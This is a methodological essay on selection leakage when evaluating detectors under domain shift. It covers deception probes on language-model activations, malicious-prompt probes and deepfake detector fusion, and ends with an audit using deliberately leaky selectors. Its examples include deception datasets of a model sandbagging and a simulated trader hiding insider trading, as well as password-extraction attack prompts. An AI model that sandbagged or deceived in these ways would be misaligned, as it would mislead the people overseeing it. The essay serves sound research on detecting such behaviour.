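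A second experiment has the same difficulty. Roth compared choosing among 1, 5 and 11 algorithms and found a gain of 0.013 in all three cases. He argues that the gain did not grow because the errors are strongly correlated, which fits the formula. He also argues that looking at the test score once is already selection, but looking at a score cannot raise it if there is no alternative to switch to.

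The clean baseline also makes the gain hard to interpret, because it picks a configuration at random and an honest selector wouldn't. Cross-validation on the training rows would often show that a random forest beats a single decision tree. Some of the 0.040 therefore comes from selection that a researcher could have done without peeking. The harm done by peeking is the difference between the peeking selector's score and an honest selector's, which this experiment does not measure.

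### How much of the tabular gain is luck

Roth uses random seeds to try to separate luck from real differences. He assumes that models differing only in their seed are equally good, so any gain from reporting the best seed is luck. In one experiment, the best of ten seeds gained 0.045 over the average seed. From this he estimates that luck makes up about 90% of the peeking gain on a dataset of median size.

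That share is uncertain, because Roth's second seed experiment gave much smaller numbers. The best of ten seeds gained 0.016 with random forests and, as expected, nothing with logistic regression. If luck contributed 0.016 of the 0.040, its share would be closer to 40%. With 100 seeds the forests gained 0.026, so the gain grew slowly with the number of tries, as expected. Roth also gives σ√(2 ln *k*) as the size of the luck term, which is too high for small pools. For ten candidates, √(2 ln 10) is 2.15, while the exact *m*<sub>10</sub> is 1.54.

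He also cut datasets down to various sizes to see how the gains depend on the number of rows.

| Rows | Peeking | Best of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.115 | +0.137 |
| 200 | +0.068 | +0.084 |
| 1,000 | +0.048 | +0.056 |
| 2,000 | +0.053 | +0.059 |
| 5,000 | +0.036 | +0.007 |
| 10,000 | +0.039 | +0.005 |

Roth concludes that the seed gain is luck, which disappears in large datasets, and that the lasting part of the peeking gain reflects real differences between algorithms. This is plausible, but the results don't closely match the theory. If luck shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, the seed gain should fall by about 68% between 200 and 2,000 rows, but it fell by only 30%. Between 2,000 and 5,000 rows it should fall by about 37%, but it fell by 88%. The set of datasets also shrinks from 239 to 152 at that point, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with the number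 of rows. The peeking gain persists partly because the experiment let the leaky side choose among several algorithms, while the clean side used only one.

Leaks that didn't involve labels had almost no effect. Fitting the scaler on training and test rows together changed the AUROC by 0.000 for both logistic regression and random forests, and by no more than 0.005 even with 50 rows. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) found that the same leak changed the AUROC by less than 0.0001 on average across eight smaller datasets. In that paper, choosing features using all the labels, including the test labels, added 0.019. Sharma had mixed at least 150 columns of pure noise into each dataset, which gave the selector many chances to find one that correlated with the labels by chance.

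Both studies split their rows at random, so the training and test data in these comparisons come from the same source. Neither tested whether the results carry over to detectors under domain shift, and they may not. A probe with a few thousand weights and a few hundred training responses has far more features per row than a dataset with 18 features and 1,900 rows. Roth found that leaky feature selection added only 0.001 on ordinary datasets but 0.018 on those with more than one feature for every ten rows. Fitting a scaler partly on an unfamiliar domain could also shift every activation noticeably, whereas including test rows from a random split barely changes the scaler.

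### A search guided by target labels

Yoo and Skapars's experiment on deception probes involves domain shift and isolates the domain-fitted gain almost completely. They took the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. They wanted to know whether a probe trained only on role-play would transfer better if it used only some of these components.

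They chose components greedily. They first trained a role-play probe on each of the 100 components alone and kept the component whose probe had the highest AUROC on labelled target data. They then added whichever component raised the AUROC most, and repeated this step until no addition raised it by more than 0.001. The probe's weights always came from role-play data, so the target labels influenced only which components the probe could use.

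A search that ends with 15 components trains nearly 1,500 probes, so luck would inflate its best score considerably. Yoo and Skapars avoided this by running the search on four fifths of the target data and scoring the result on the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth.

| Target | Baseline probe | Components chosen without target labels | Greedy search with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
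| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

In the report set, a simulated trader decides whether to admit having used a tip. In sandbagging, a model underperforms on purpose. The gains of about 0.22 are far larger than 0.076, the most that luck would add on average in the 32-probe example, and the winner's curse can't explain them because scoring used separate data. The greedy scores are still only an upper bound, because the search used labels from the target domain.

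The middle column shows that the domain-fitted gain depends on which honest selector it is compared with. For that column, a language model read the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and judged whether the contrast between them would help detect deception elsewhere. Without any target labels, the 19 components it rated highest recovered 78% of the greedy search's advantage on the insider-trading set, but only 25% on sandbagging.

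Yoo and Skapars did not test the components chosen for one target on another, which would have shown directly whether the gain carries over. Their lists of chosen components suggest that it might not. The 13 components for the report set and the 15 for sandbagging have three in common. The third target, another insider-trading set in which the trader has to confirm an earlier denial, has seven components, two in common with sandbagging and none with the report set. Random selection would give about four shared components on average across the three pairs of targets, and there are five. The overlap therefore gives no sign of a common core of components, but the choice could still transfer, since different components may work equally well.

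Access to the target labels does not guarantee a gain either. Yoo and Skapars also trained a probe on target data, ranked the components by how heavily that probe used them, and trained a role-play probe on the top ones. The role-play probe scored below chance on sandbagging.

### The best probe for every dataset

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report an oracle gain that comes partly from luck and partly from how well the chosen probe fits the dataset. They trained probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B model with pairs of instructions, one honest and one deceptive, as in the deception probes described earlier. They used one general baseline pair and one pair for each of 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and forgery, and tested the probes on ten deception datasets.

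The baseline probe averaged 0.689. A single probe chosen on validation samples averaged 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Picking the best of the 16 specialized probes separately for each dataset, after seeing the scores, gave 0.797, a gain of 0.108. Natarajan and colleagues call this last figure a post-hoc oracle. The 0.032 gain also relied on some test-domain labels, because the validation samples came from three of the ten datasets. The researchers never reused those samples for scoring, which prevents a probe's lucky results on them from inflating its final score, but doesn't remove any advantage from choosing a probe that fits those three datasets.

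The oracle score is computed on the same labels used to pick the probe, so part of the 0.108 gain is due to the winner's curse. The size of this effect varies with the dataset. AI Liar, the smallest dataset, has 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses, which gives a standard error of about 0.071 at an AUROC of 0.70. With 16 equally good probes, luck alone would add 0.126 if their errors were independent and 0.049 if the errors had a correlation of 0.85. On another dataset, where the model is pressured to misstate facts it knows, the baseline scored 0.374 and the best specialized probe scored 0.697. Luck would add no more than about 0.07 there on average, even with independent errors, so most of the 0.323 improvement must be real. That improvement accounts for 0.032 of the average gain of 0.108.

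Natarajan and colleagues tested whether the best probe on one half of a dataset is also the best on the other half. They split every dataset in ten different ways, picked the best probe on one half, and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance, and was in the top three in 67%. So the probes do differ in how well they suit each dataset. But ranks don't show how much of the 0.108 remains on the second half. A probe can come first on both halves while its lead shrinks, and in 55% of cases another probe did better. The chosen probe's average AUROC on the second half would show how much remains, and it could be calculated from the same runs.

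Natarajan and colleagues also asked whether one can match a probe to a dataset in advance, knowing only the kind of deception. They had a model generate a synthetic dataset for each of the 16 kinds. The matching probe beat the baseline on 12 of the 16 datasets and ranked in the top three on eight, compared with about three expected by chance if all 16 probes were equally good. They conclude that the oracle's ceiling is achievable in advance, which is too strong. The synthetic data came from prompts that named the behaviour each probe was built to detect, and real deception seldom comes with such a label. The matching probe also missed the top three half the time, so it would fall short of an oracle that always has the best probe.

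In the researchers' sweep over 2,000 probes, the instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the layer 2.7%, although they tried only three layers. In the model above, the spread of true scores, τ, is therefore large for instruction pairs and much smaller for those layers. Peeking at instruction pairs could produce a large domain-fitted gain, while most of the gain from peeking at the three layers might well be luck.

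### One choice for several test domains

Yoo and Skapars's greedy search and the oracle of Natarajan and colleagues could both make a new choice for each test set. In an earlier study of image classifiers, *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much a selector loses when it has to make one choice for several test sets. They used the image collections DomainNet, whose six domains are styles such as sketches and paintings, and NICO++, whose six are backgrounds such as grass and water. In each collection, they trained classifiers on three domains, tested them on the other three, and then swapped the two groups.

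For each group, the table gives the accuracy advantage, in percentage points, of settings an oracle chose using the test scores over settings chosen on held-out training data. The oracle chose the settings with the best average over one, two or three test domains.

| Test domains | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
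| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The oracle's advantage shrinks about as much as one would expect if how well a setting does in one domain were unrelated to how well it does in another. Averaging *K* unrelated scores reduces their spread by a factor of √*K*, so the advantage should fall by 29% with two domains and by 42% with three. If the same settings were best everywhere, it wouldn't shrink at all. In the first three rows, it fell by 24% to 33% with two domains and by 35% to 42% with three. In the last row, it fell faster, by 53% and 79%.

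Yu and colleagues recommend testing every trained model on several domains for this reason. Their oracle selected models using the same test scores it reported, so its advantage includes some luck. Averaging across domains reduces luck and domain-specific fit by the same factor, so the figures cannot separate the two. Requiring one choice for all domains still leaves more than half of the oracle's advantage in three of the four groups, so it limits the damage from peeking but does not prevent it.

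## When the held-out domain is not independent

Selecting a detector on data from the same source as the test data can leak information about the test domain, even if the test data are not used for selection. For example, a researcher might choose among the 32 layer probes by their scores on one of Yoo and Skapars's two insider-trading sets, then test the chosen probe on the other. That probe may have scored well because of wording about trades and tips that both sets share, and the test result would then be a poor guide to how well it detects deception elsewhere.

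The relabelling test can miss this dependence. Suppose 50 of the 100 honest test responses also appear, correctly labelled, in the data that the selector uses. An auditor who swaps the labels only in the test file leaves those copies unchanged, so the selector picks the same layer as before and passes. The auditor could relabel the copies too, but datasets that share only a face or a prompt template have no copies to relabel. The remedy is to put related datasets either all in training or all in the test.

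### Grouping datasets into families

A domain family is a group of datasets connected by shared source material, such as people, genuine recordings, prompts or templates. Two datasets belong to the same family if they share material directly or through a chain of other datasets. If dataset A shares recordings with B, and B shares people with C, all three form one family. Strictly, a test on A only requires leaving B out of training, but grouping all three keeps the families from overlapping, which makes averages and error bars easier to interpret.

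Documentation reveals some of the links between datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to recognise malicious prompts, using 18 datasets. He merged Gandalf and Mosscap because both consist of attempts to extract a password from a model with the same system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message). Every prompt in the two sets is an attack, so a probe trained on Mosscap could catch all of Gandalf just by responding to the system prompt.

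Researchers can find other links only by comparing the data. Identical files have the same hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Re-encoding a video changes its hash, so researchers also need to compare frames or embeddings. Fomin compared embeddings and found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact duplicates in other datasets. Leaving out one dataset at a time doesn't eliminate the resulting leakage, though Fomin writes that it does. When he leaves out one harmless dataset, copies of its prompts stay in training as part of another, with the correct label.

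Fomin's probe on Llama had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when he left out one dataset at a time. *Latent Undertow* (2026) applies his procedure to 29 datasets and reports a similar drop, from 0.998 to 0.918 for the best probe. Even the lower scores may be too high if related datasets stayed in training. When Fomin left out whole categories of attack, the AUROC fell by another 0.028. The largest drop was on AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of direct requests for harmful content, where accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when both were left out of training. Shared material may explain part of that drop, but the probe had also lost its main examples of that kind of attack.

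Leaving out datasets does not prevent ordinary selection leakage either. For his Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin chose the layer with the best average accuracy on the left-out datasets, so the labels of every test set influenced the choice.

### Four deepfake detectors and the ways to combine them

Collins, Li and Nguyen (2026), in *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection*, measured what happens when related datasets stay in training. They wanted to find the best way to combine four detectors of faked video, one each for visual flaws in frames, unnatural motion, traces in the frequency spectrum and distorted facial features. All four were trained on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated videos, and their weights stayed frozen throughout the comparison. Individually, the detectors scored between 0.680 (frequency) and 0.931 (frames).

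The simplest way to combine the four detectors is to average their scores. A weighted average gives more weight to detectors with a lower Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome) on the training data. Collins and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to the four scores. A router is more flexible because it chooses new weights for every video. Feature fusion instead trains a linear classifier on the detectors' concatenated internal features, and it has by far the most weights to fit.

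The router's score for a video always lies between the lowest and highest of the four detector scores, so an ideal router would give every fake the highest of its four scores and every genuine video the lowest. This oracle reaches an AUROC of 0.9997, compared with 0.949 for the weighted average. Collins and colleagues point out that this result is no evidence that a real router would help, because the oracle has to know the label of every video.

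They also trained a model to predict which detector would do best on each video, and its predictions were correct 84% of the time on unseen families. A router that always used the predicted detector still scored only 0.940. The best detector for a fake is by definition the one that gives the highest score, and the best for a genuine video is the one that gives the lowest, so predicting the best detector is close to predicting the label. When that prediction is wrong, the router tends to pick the worst of the four scores.

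### From random folds to whole families

Collins and colleagues grouped the evaluation's 22 datasets into 12 families. Six subsets of FaceForensics++ form one family. Another contains three versions of the celebrity deepfake collection Celeb-DF and a related dataset, DFDM. Two more families have two datasets each, and each of the remaining eight datasets is its own family.

Collins and colleagues split the videos into training and test sets for the combiners in three ways. Random folds mix videos from all the datasets, so a combiner trains on other videos from the dataset it is tested on. Leave-one-dataset-out removes that dataset from training but keeps the others in its family. When the combiner is tested on the second version of Celeb-DF, for example, the first and third remain in the training set. Leave-one-family-out removes the whole family. The table gives the differences in AUROC,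 in points, averaged over the 12 families and three seeds.

| Left out of combiner training | Feature fusion minus weighted average | Router minus plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Random videos | +3.71 | +0.36 |
| One dataset | +1.19 | +0.16 |
| One family | +0.28 | −0.07 |

Collins and colleagues call a difference significant if its 95% confidence interval, computed by resampling families, excludes zero. Feature fusion's advantage was significant for all three seeds in the first two rows and for none in the last. The router's advantage was significant only with random folds. The weighted average beat the plain average by 0.26 to 0.29 points under all three procedures. It fits only four weights beyond the calibration of each detector, so it has little room to adapt to particular people or cameras.

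These averages understate the effect of siblings. Eight datasets have no siblings, so leaving out the dataset is the same as leaving out the family. The fall from 1.19 to 0.28 must therefore come entirely from the other four families, where it averages about 2.7 points.

The ladder results show that most of the advantage of feature fusion depends on having related data in training, but they don't show why. Sibling datasets may share people and genuine videos, and they can also resemble each other in filming and forgery methods. Leaving out a whole family also gives the combiner less training data.

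### Separating the folds from the scoring

Researchers also test deepfake detectors by leaving out one manipulation, meaning the fakes that one method produced in one dataset. The dataset's genuine videos and its other fakes stay in training. Feature fusion beat the weighted average by 2.57 points under this procedure. The gain could come from the change in what is held out or from the change in scoring, since the final figure is now an average over manipulations instead of families.

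Collins and colleagues therefore varied the two separately. Each cell below shows the advantage of feature fusion over the weighted average, in points, across 12 runs (four sets of detectors, three seeds each), with the number of significant runs in brackets.

| Left out of combiner training | Scores averaged over families | Scores averaged over manipulations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole family | +0.21 (0 of 12) | −0.45 (0 of 12) |
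| One manipulation | +2.17 (12 of 12) | +2.57 (12 of 12) |

Moving from the first row to the second changes only the combiner's training data and adds 1.96 points in one column and 3.02 in the other. Moving between columns changes only the scoring and shifts the result by −0.66 points in one row and +0.40 in the other. The folds therefore account for nearly all of the gain. Collins and colleagues call this a pure effect of the folds, which is slightly too strong, since the effect is about one point larger when they average over manipulations.

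The 12 runs in a cell share their videos and many of their detectors, so they are not 12 independent confirmations. "12 of 12" means only that the result does not depend on a particular seed or set of detectors. "0 of 12" does not rule out a small real advantage, because with so few families the test could easily miss one below about two points. Still, a researcher would confidently choose feature fusion if they left out one manipulation at a time, but would have no clear reason to choose it if they left out whole families instead.

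### Forty-eight shared videos

Collins and colleagues originally grouped their datasets into 13 families, with DFDM in a family of its own. When they checked the grouping, they found that DFDM contained exact copies of 48 of the 178 genuine videos in the second version of Celeb-DF. Their procedure was meant to be strict, but it had left those copies in the training data whenever they tested on Celeb-DF. They moved DFDM into the Celeb-DF family and recomputed all their results.

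Published documentation could have revealed the link earlier. *Model Attribution of Face-swap Deepfake Videos* (Jia, Li and Lyu, 2022), which introduced DFDM, includes a table that lists 59 people for both DFDM and Celeb-DF. Lyu had helped create both datasets. The matching counts only suggest a link, but *FAME* (2025), a paper on tracing fakes to the models that made them, states that DFDM used real videos from Celeb-DF.

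With the old grouping and seed 42, feature fusion had a significant advantage of 0.96 points even when whole families were left out. Correcting the grouping reduced the advantage to 0.70, which was no longer significant. The other two seeds gave 0.03 and 0.11, so most of seed 42's lead was unrelated to DFDM. Someone who used only that seed and the old grouping would have reported a significant gain under an apparently strict procedure.

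DeeperForensics, another of the 22 datasets, reuses genuine videos from FaceForensics++, but Collins and colleagues did not group the two together. Regrouping would change only the combiner's training data, and all four detectors had already been trained on FaceForensics++. The frame detector's highest score, 0.990, was on DeeperForensics.

To see whether the grouping mattered, they merged these two families in one check, giving 11 units, and split two others in another, giving 14. The weighted average always had a significant advantage over the plain average, but the router never did. Dropping FaceForensics++ from the evaluation changed little, although DeeperForensics stayed in. They do not report these checks for feature fusion, which had the largest apparent gain.

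### A familiar class in the novel test split

Related data in training can also lower a score if the detector's task is to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Researchers fit such a detector on familiar data alone, and it scores each new input by its distance from that data. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, tested one on documents in which memos were supposed to be the novel class. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, far below chance.

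The memos were not novel, because the underlying model had trained on them and they were among the familiar documents used to fit the detector. The detector therefore tended to rank memos as more familiar than new documents from the other classes. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the score rose to 0.911.

The leak also distorted the comparison between detectors. Two standard methods, one based on Mahalanobis distance (distance from the average, adjusted for the spread of the data) and one on distance to the nearest neighbours, scored 0.555 and 0.634 with the leak. Without it, they scored 0.937 and 0.924. The nearest-neighbour method was clearly ahead on the leaked split, so a researcher would have chosen it, although the Mahalanobis method is slightly better on the clean split.

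Balachandran turned this pattern into a two-condition test called a "leak fingerprint". A linear classifier given the labels must separate the supposedly novel class from the rest with an AUROC of at least 0.95, and the better of the two standard methods, which get no labels, must score below 0.65.

A leaked class should be easy to detect with labels, because the model has learned to tell it apart from other classes, but hard to detect by its distance from familiar data, because its examples are also in the fit set. A class that is merely hard to detect should not be easy to detect even with labels. For example, newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, which were new to the model, scored between 0.51 and 0.60 without labels and only 0.882 with them.

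To validate the test, Balachandran created known leaks in four image classifiers spanning two architectures and two datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The test flagged 18 of 20 leaked cases and passed 31 of 32 clean ones. Both misses involved the class "cat". The false alarm came from showing CIFAR-10 images to a CIFAR-100 model, whose finer classes cover much of the same content. The 52 cases come from only four models, so the error rates are much less certain than they would be with 52 independent cases.

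In this validation, the second condition alone would have given the same decisions, because only one of the 52 cases fell below 0.95 with labels, and that case scored 0.926 without them. The main evidence for needing both conditions is the Mac hardware example, where the first condition prevented a false alarm.

Balachandran considers it more reliable to remove the suspect class from the fit set, refit the detector and compare the results. In 20 matched pairs, the better score without labels ranged from 0.25 to 0.78 with the class included and from 0.81 to 1.00 with it removed. This comparison isolates the cause well but is less useful as an audit, because anyone who can find the class in the fit set has already found the leak.

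On 24 standard pairs of image datasets, the fingerprint gave only one alarm, the same false one as before. But when Balachandran applied it to the model's embeddings, the representation he recommends for audits, it flagged the original memo leak with only two of five seeds. The 0.326 came from a different representation, based on how the model responds when parts of it are switched off. An index of how much a class mixes with its neighbours had an AUROC of 0.52 on the 52 cases, no better than chance. Leaked classes form separate clusters within the familiar data, so searching for overlap does not find them.

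### The price of strict grouping

Grouping 22 datasets into 12 families leaves fewer units to average over, so one unusual family can noticeably change the result. If researchers count every shared person or template as a link, chains of links may join all the datasets into a single family, leaving nothing to test on. Even a strict grouping accounts only for overlap that researchers know about. Collins and colleagues, for example, could not fully check whether the large models underlying their detectors had been trained on some of the test videos.

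Leaving out whole families may also make results too pessimistic, because the data a detector sees in use can share sources with its training data. A video platform may want to protect the same politicians whose recordings its detector was trained on, and attackers may reuse published prompts. Fomin notes that leaving out datasets can make results too pessimistic or too optimistic when the datasets do not resemble real traffic.

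This objection is reasonable for people and templates, but weaker for exact copies, because a platform can look up a video it has already labelled and needs a detector only for the others. A developer who expects familiar people can test that case by holding out new recordings of them and reporting the score beside the one for unseen families. Feature fusion might well be worth using for familiar people, even though Collins and colleagues found no reliable advantage on unseen families.

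## Deliberately leaky selectors as positive controls

Suppose an auditor checks the 32-layer example for selection leakage by comparing the researcher's chosen layer with one picked at random. Both score about 0.70 on the test domain, so the auditor reports no sign of leakage. But a bug in the harness could produce the same result. If the harness always loads the layer 12 probe regardless of which layer the selector returns, every selector gets the same score, even one that reads all the test labels. A clean result is therefore weak evidence until the same audit has detected a known leak.

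As a positive control, the auditor can include a selector that is deliberately allowed to see the test data. If this selector's score does not rise, the audit cannot be relied on to detect leakage in other selectors.

This practice has no standard name, and no published study appears to use honest, random and leaky selectors together to audit detectors under distribution shift. The procedure below combines methods that researchers have used separately: oracle selection in domain generalization, comparisons of leaky and clean pipelines in biomedical prediction, and planted contamination in language-model benchmark research.

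### Three selectors in one harness

1. Freeze the candidate pool. Train all 32 probes, save their weights and score directions, and add or remove none of them afterwards.
2. Write down the three selectors and the data that each may read. The honest selector takes the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out role-play data, the random selector takes any layer with equal probability, and the leaky selector takes the layer with the highest AUROC on the test domain.
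3. Run all three through the same harness and give only the leaky one the test labels.
4. Record the layer that each selector returns, and confirm that the leaky one returned the layer with the highest test score.
5. Score the three choices on the same 200 test responses and compare the differences between them.

Freezing the pool doesn't help if the candidates already contain a leak, because the leak raises all three scores together. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (Lu and Yan, 2026) describes a case from graph anomaly detection, where detectors look for unusual graphs such as molecules. The paper introducing the UB-GOLD benchmark discloses that settings were tuned on test scores. It does not mention that the benchmark's training code also keeps the checkpoint (the model as saved at one point in training) with the highest test AUROC from every run. If an auditor froze a pool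 of those checkpoints, every candidate would contain the leak. The pool should instead contain all the saved checkpoints, so that the three selectors have to choose among them.

*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) is a good example to follow for the second step. It compares rules for choosing image classifiers and states a "leakage boundary". The rules may use training and validation labels from the original images, but nothing from the shifted images or the original test set. An oracle that uses the shifted images serves only as a reference.

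The random selector's expected score is the average score of the 32 probes, so the auditor can calculate it exactly. A few random draws are still worth running to check that the harness's score changes with the selected probe.

Testing all three selectors on the same responses makes the comparison much more precise. If two probes each have an AUROC of 0.70 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their AUROCs has a standard error of about 0.016. The standard error would be about 0.052 if the auditor tested each probe on a separate sample of 200 responses.

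The leaky selector picks the probe with the highest measured score in the pool, so on those same responses it can never score below the honest selector. Even if all 32 probes were equally good, it would usually score higher by chance. A positive difference therefore shows that the labels reached the selector and that its choice affected the final score, but it doesn't show that any layer is better than another.

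### Peeking at one half of the test domain

The auditor can remove the winner's curse by splitting the test domain into two halves, each with 50 honest and 50 deceptive responses. The leaky selector picks the layer with the best AUROC on one half, and the harness scores all three selectors on the other. The auditor then swaps the halves, averages the two results, and repeats this over many random splits. Responses to the same scenario should stay in the same half, because otherwise the same chance variation can affect the scores on both halves.

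In the earlier model of 32 probes that differ in quality, a full peek averages 0.767 and a split-half peek averages 0.754. The winner's curse accounts for 0.009 of the 0.013 difference. The other 0.004 is a real loss, because the split-half selector has only half as many labels to choose with. If the probes were all equally good, the full peek would average 0.724 and the split-half peek would average 0.700, which is also what a random choice would average.

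Lu and Yan's experiment is the closest published form of this control. They compared ways of choosing a checkpoint from the same training run, with all other settings fixed. Over UB-GOLD's 12 detectors and nine datasets, choosing by test AUROC scored 5.12 points higher on average than taking the final checkpoint (95% confidence interval 3.97 to 6.24). They also chose checkpoints on one labelled half of the test graphs and scored them on the other half, and they estimate from this that about half of the gain comes from selecting and reporting on the same graphs.

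The winner's curse probably accounts for somewhat less than that half, because the split-half selector also had fewer labels. The remaining gain is still an oracle gain, because these detectors train only on normal graphs and a deployer would usually have no labelled anomalies.

### Reading the three scores

All the AUROCs in this table are invented. They assume the running example, with 100 responses per class.

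| Pattern | Random | Honest | Leaky, full peek | Leaky, split-half | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky well above honest | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.75 | The pool has headroom and the harness passes leaks through; the honest selector is not cleared |
| Honest level with leaky, both above random | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 | Good selection or hidden peeking |
| All three level | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 | Uninformative |
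| Full peek below honest | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 | Fault in the harness |

When the leaky selector scores 0.77 and the honest one 0.71, the audit has detected a known leak. The split-half score of 0.75 shows that some layers really do suit the test domain better, so peeking would have raised the honest selector's score. Its lower score therefore rules out thorough peeking, but not limited peeking. In the model above, a researcher who looked at labels for five responses of each class would average about 0.73, well below the score from a full peek. A researcher who would drop layer 12 only after a disastrous test score may also end up at 0.71.

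An honest score of 0.76 could mean that role-play data is a good guide to the test domain. The auditor can check this by comparing how the two domains rank the 32 layers. If the role-play scores barely differ between layers, as in Bajwa and Poesio's cross-validation, the honest rule had little basis for choosing a layer. A random choice would pick one of the two best layers about 6% of the time (2 in 32), so a single good result doesn't rule out chance.

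A second test domain makes leaks easier to detect, because a rule that uses only role-play data returns the same layer for every test domain. If a supposedly honest rule picks a different layer when the test domain changes, while the training data and random seeds stay fixed, something from the test domain influenced the choice. Hidden use of test data is common enough to take seriously. Lu and Yan examined 14 code bases besides UB-GOLD and found that eight used test labels to choose checkpoints or settings.

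If all three selectors score about the same, peeking gave no advantage, so we can't tell from the honest selector's score whether it peeked. The full peek's 0.72 is about what luck would produce, and it disappears in the split-half version. Yoo and Skapars found a real example in their easiest test set, where nearly every way of choosing components did about equally well, and they called the result uninformative.

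An auditor can add a candidate with a known advantage, such as a probe trained on a separate labelled sample from the test domain. The leaky selector should pick this candidate, and the selector's score should jump. This confirms that the harness works, but it doesn't measure how much a selector could gain by choosing among the original candidates.

If a full peek scores 0.68 and the honest selector scores 0.74, the harness has a bug. The labels may be misaligned with the responses, or the harness may have scored a different layer from the one the selector returned. In the split-half version, a small deficit can be due to chance.

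These readings don't depend on whether the leaky score is far above 0.5. Selection can make even a nearly useless candidate score well above chance. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of activation probes and guard models, choosing the layer alone raised a random direction's AUROC to 0.71. The paper therefore compares its main detector's 0.952 with a floor of 0.714 instead of 0.5.

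### Changing the size of the leak

A selector that reads every test label is a very large leak. To find the smallest leak that the audit would register, the auditor can vary the number of labels the leaky selector receives and the number of candidates it chooses from. In the split-half design, its expected gain over a random choice is

*m*<sub>k</sub> · τ² / √(τ² + *s*<sub>n</sub>²),

where *m*<sub>k</sub> is again the average of the largest of *k* standard normal draws, τ is the spread of the true AUROCs, and *s*<sub>n</sub> is the part of a probe's error, with *n* labelled responses per class, that it doesn't share with the other probes. The table uses τ = 0.03 and a correlation of 0.9.

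| Labelled responses per class | 2 candidates | 8 candidates | 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.039 |
| 25 | 0.013 | 0.034 | 0.049 |
| 50 | 0.015 | 0.037 | 0.054 |

Five labels per class give more than half of the gain from fifty. The normal approximation is rough for such small samples, but a researcher clearly doesn't need many labelled examples to benefit. With 200 test responses, the difference between one probe and the pool average has a standard error of a little over 0.01. The audit would therefore often detect a leak of five labels per class when there are 32 candidates, but would usually miss a leak of any size when there are only two.

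The auditor can also give the leaky selector wrong labels. If the classes are balanced and a fraction *f* of the labels is flipped at random, a probe with AUROC *A* will appear to have

0.5 + (1 − 2*f*)(*A* − 0.5).

Flipping a quarter of the labels halves the apparent differences between probes. In the example with 32 candidates and 50 labels per class, this reduces the expected gain from 0.054 to about 0.040. Flipping half the labels leaves no information in them, so the leaky selector chooses at random.

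Sharma measured this kind of dose-response curve on tabular data, with the leak in a feature rather than a selector. Sharma gave each row a random category unrelated to its label, then replaced each category with the average label of its rows, including test rows. With about two rows per category, the leak added 5.87 points of AUROC. With five, ten, twenty and fifty rows, it added 2.87, 1.24, 0.84 and 0.61 points, respectively. The leak weakens as categories grow because a row's own label makes up roughly 1/*c* of the average over *c* rows.

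The same dose of leakage can have very different effects depending on the dataset and the model. With about five rows per category, the leak added 9.79 points on a dataset with a clean AUROC of 0.703 but almost nothing on one with a clean AUROC of 0.997, which left little room to improve. When Sharma copied a fifth of the test rows into the training set, random forests gained 2.55 points and logistic regression gained only 0.65. An auditor therefore has to measure the dose-response curve in the harness under audit rather than borrow it from another study.

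### A leaky pipeline beside a guarded one

*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) presents a software package that compares an intentionally leaky pipeline with a guarded one in biomedical prediction. The demonstration uses 40 simulated patients with three measurements each. Both pipelines use the same five folds, which keep each patient's measurements together. The guarded model reaches an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance, because its three features are noise. The leaky model reaches 0.92 with one additional feature, the patient's own average outcome.

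This leak goes into the candidates, so it isn't selection leakage, but the comparison carries over. For each repeat *r* of the cross-validation, the package calculates

Δ<sub>r</sub> = leaky score − guarded score

and averages these differences. A sign-flip test then asks whether they could be noise. If the leak had no systematic effect, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so the test reverses the signs in every possible combination and counts how often the average comes out at least as high as the real one.

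For example, if five differences were 0.02, 0.03, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.02, only the original of the 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 sign patterns would give an average as high as 0.024, so the one-sided *p*-value would be 1/32, or 0.031. If the third difference were −0.01 instead, two patterns would reach the observed average and the *p*-value would be 0.063. The package gives no *p*-value for fewer than five repeats, and the recommended minimum is 20. It also gives none if the two pipelines used different folds, since the folds could then explain the difference.

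The test can mislead when the leak is a peeking selector. A full peek never scores below the honest selector, so the differences between them are never negative, and the test would tend to show a significant effect even if all the probes in the pool were equally good. The split-half differences avoid this problem because they average zero when there is nothing to gain.

Repeats on one dataset also reuse the same examples, so twenty positive differences are not independent evidence. Korkmaz checked the test's false-alarm rate with 20 independently drawn datasets per trial and found 8%, which is statistically compatible with the intended 5%. That check doesn't cover repeated splits of a single dataset. An auditor with several unrelated test families could calculate the average difference for each family and flip the signs of those averages.

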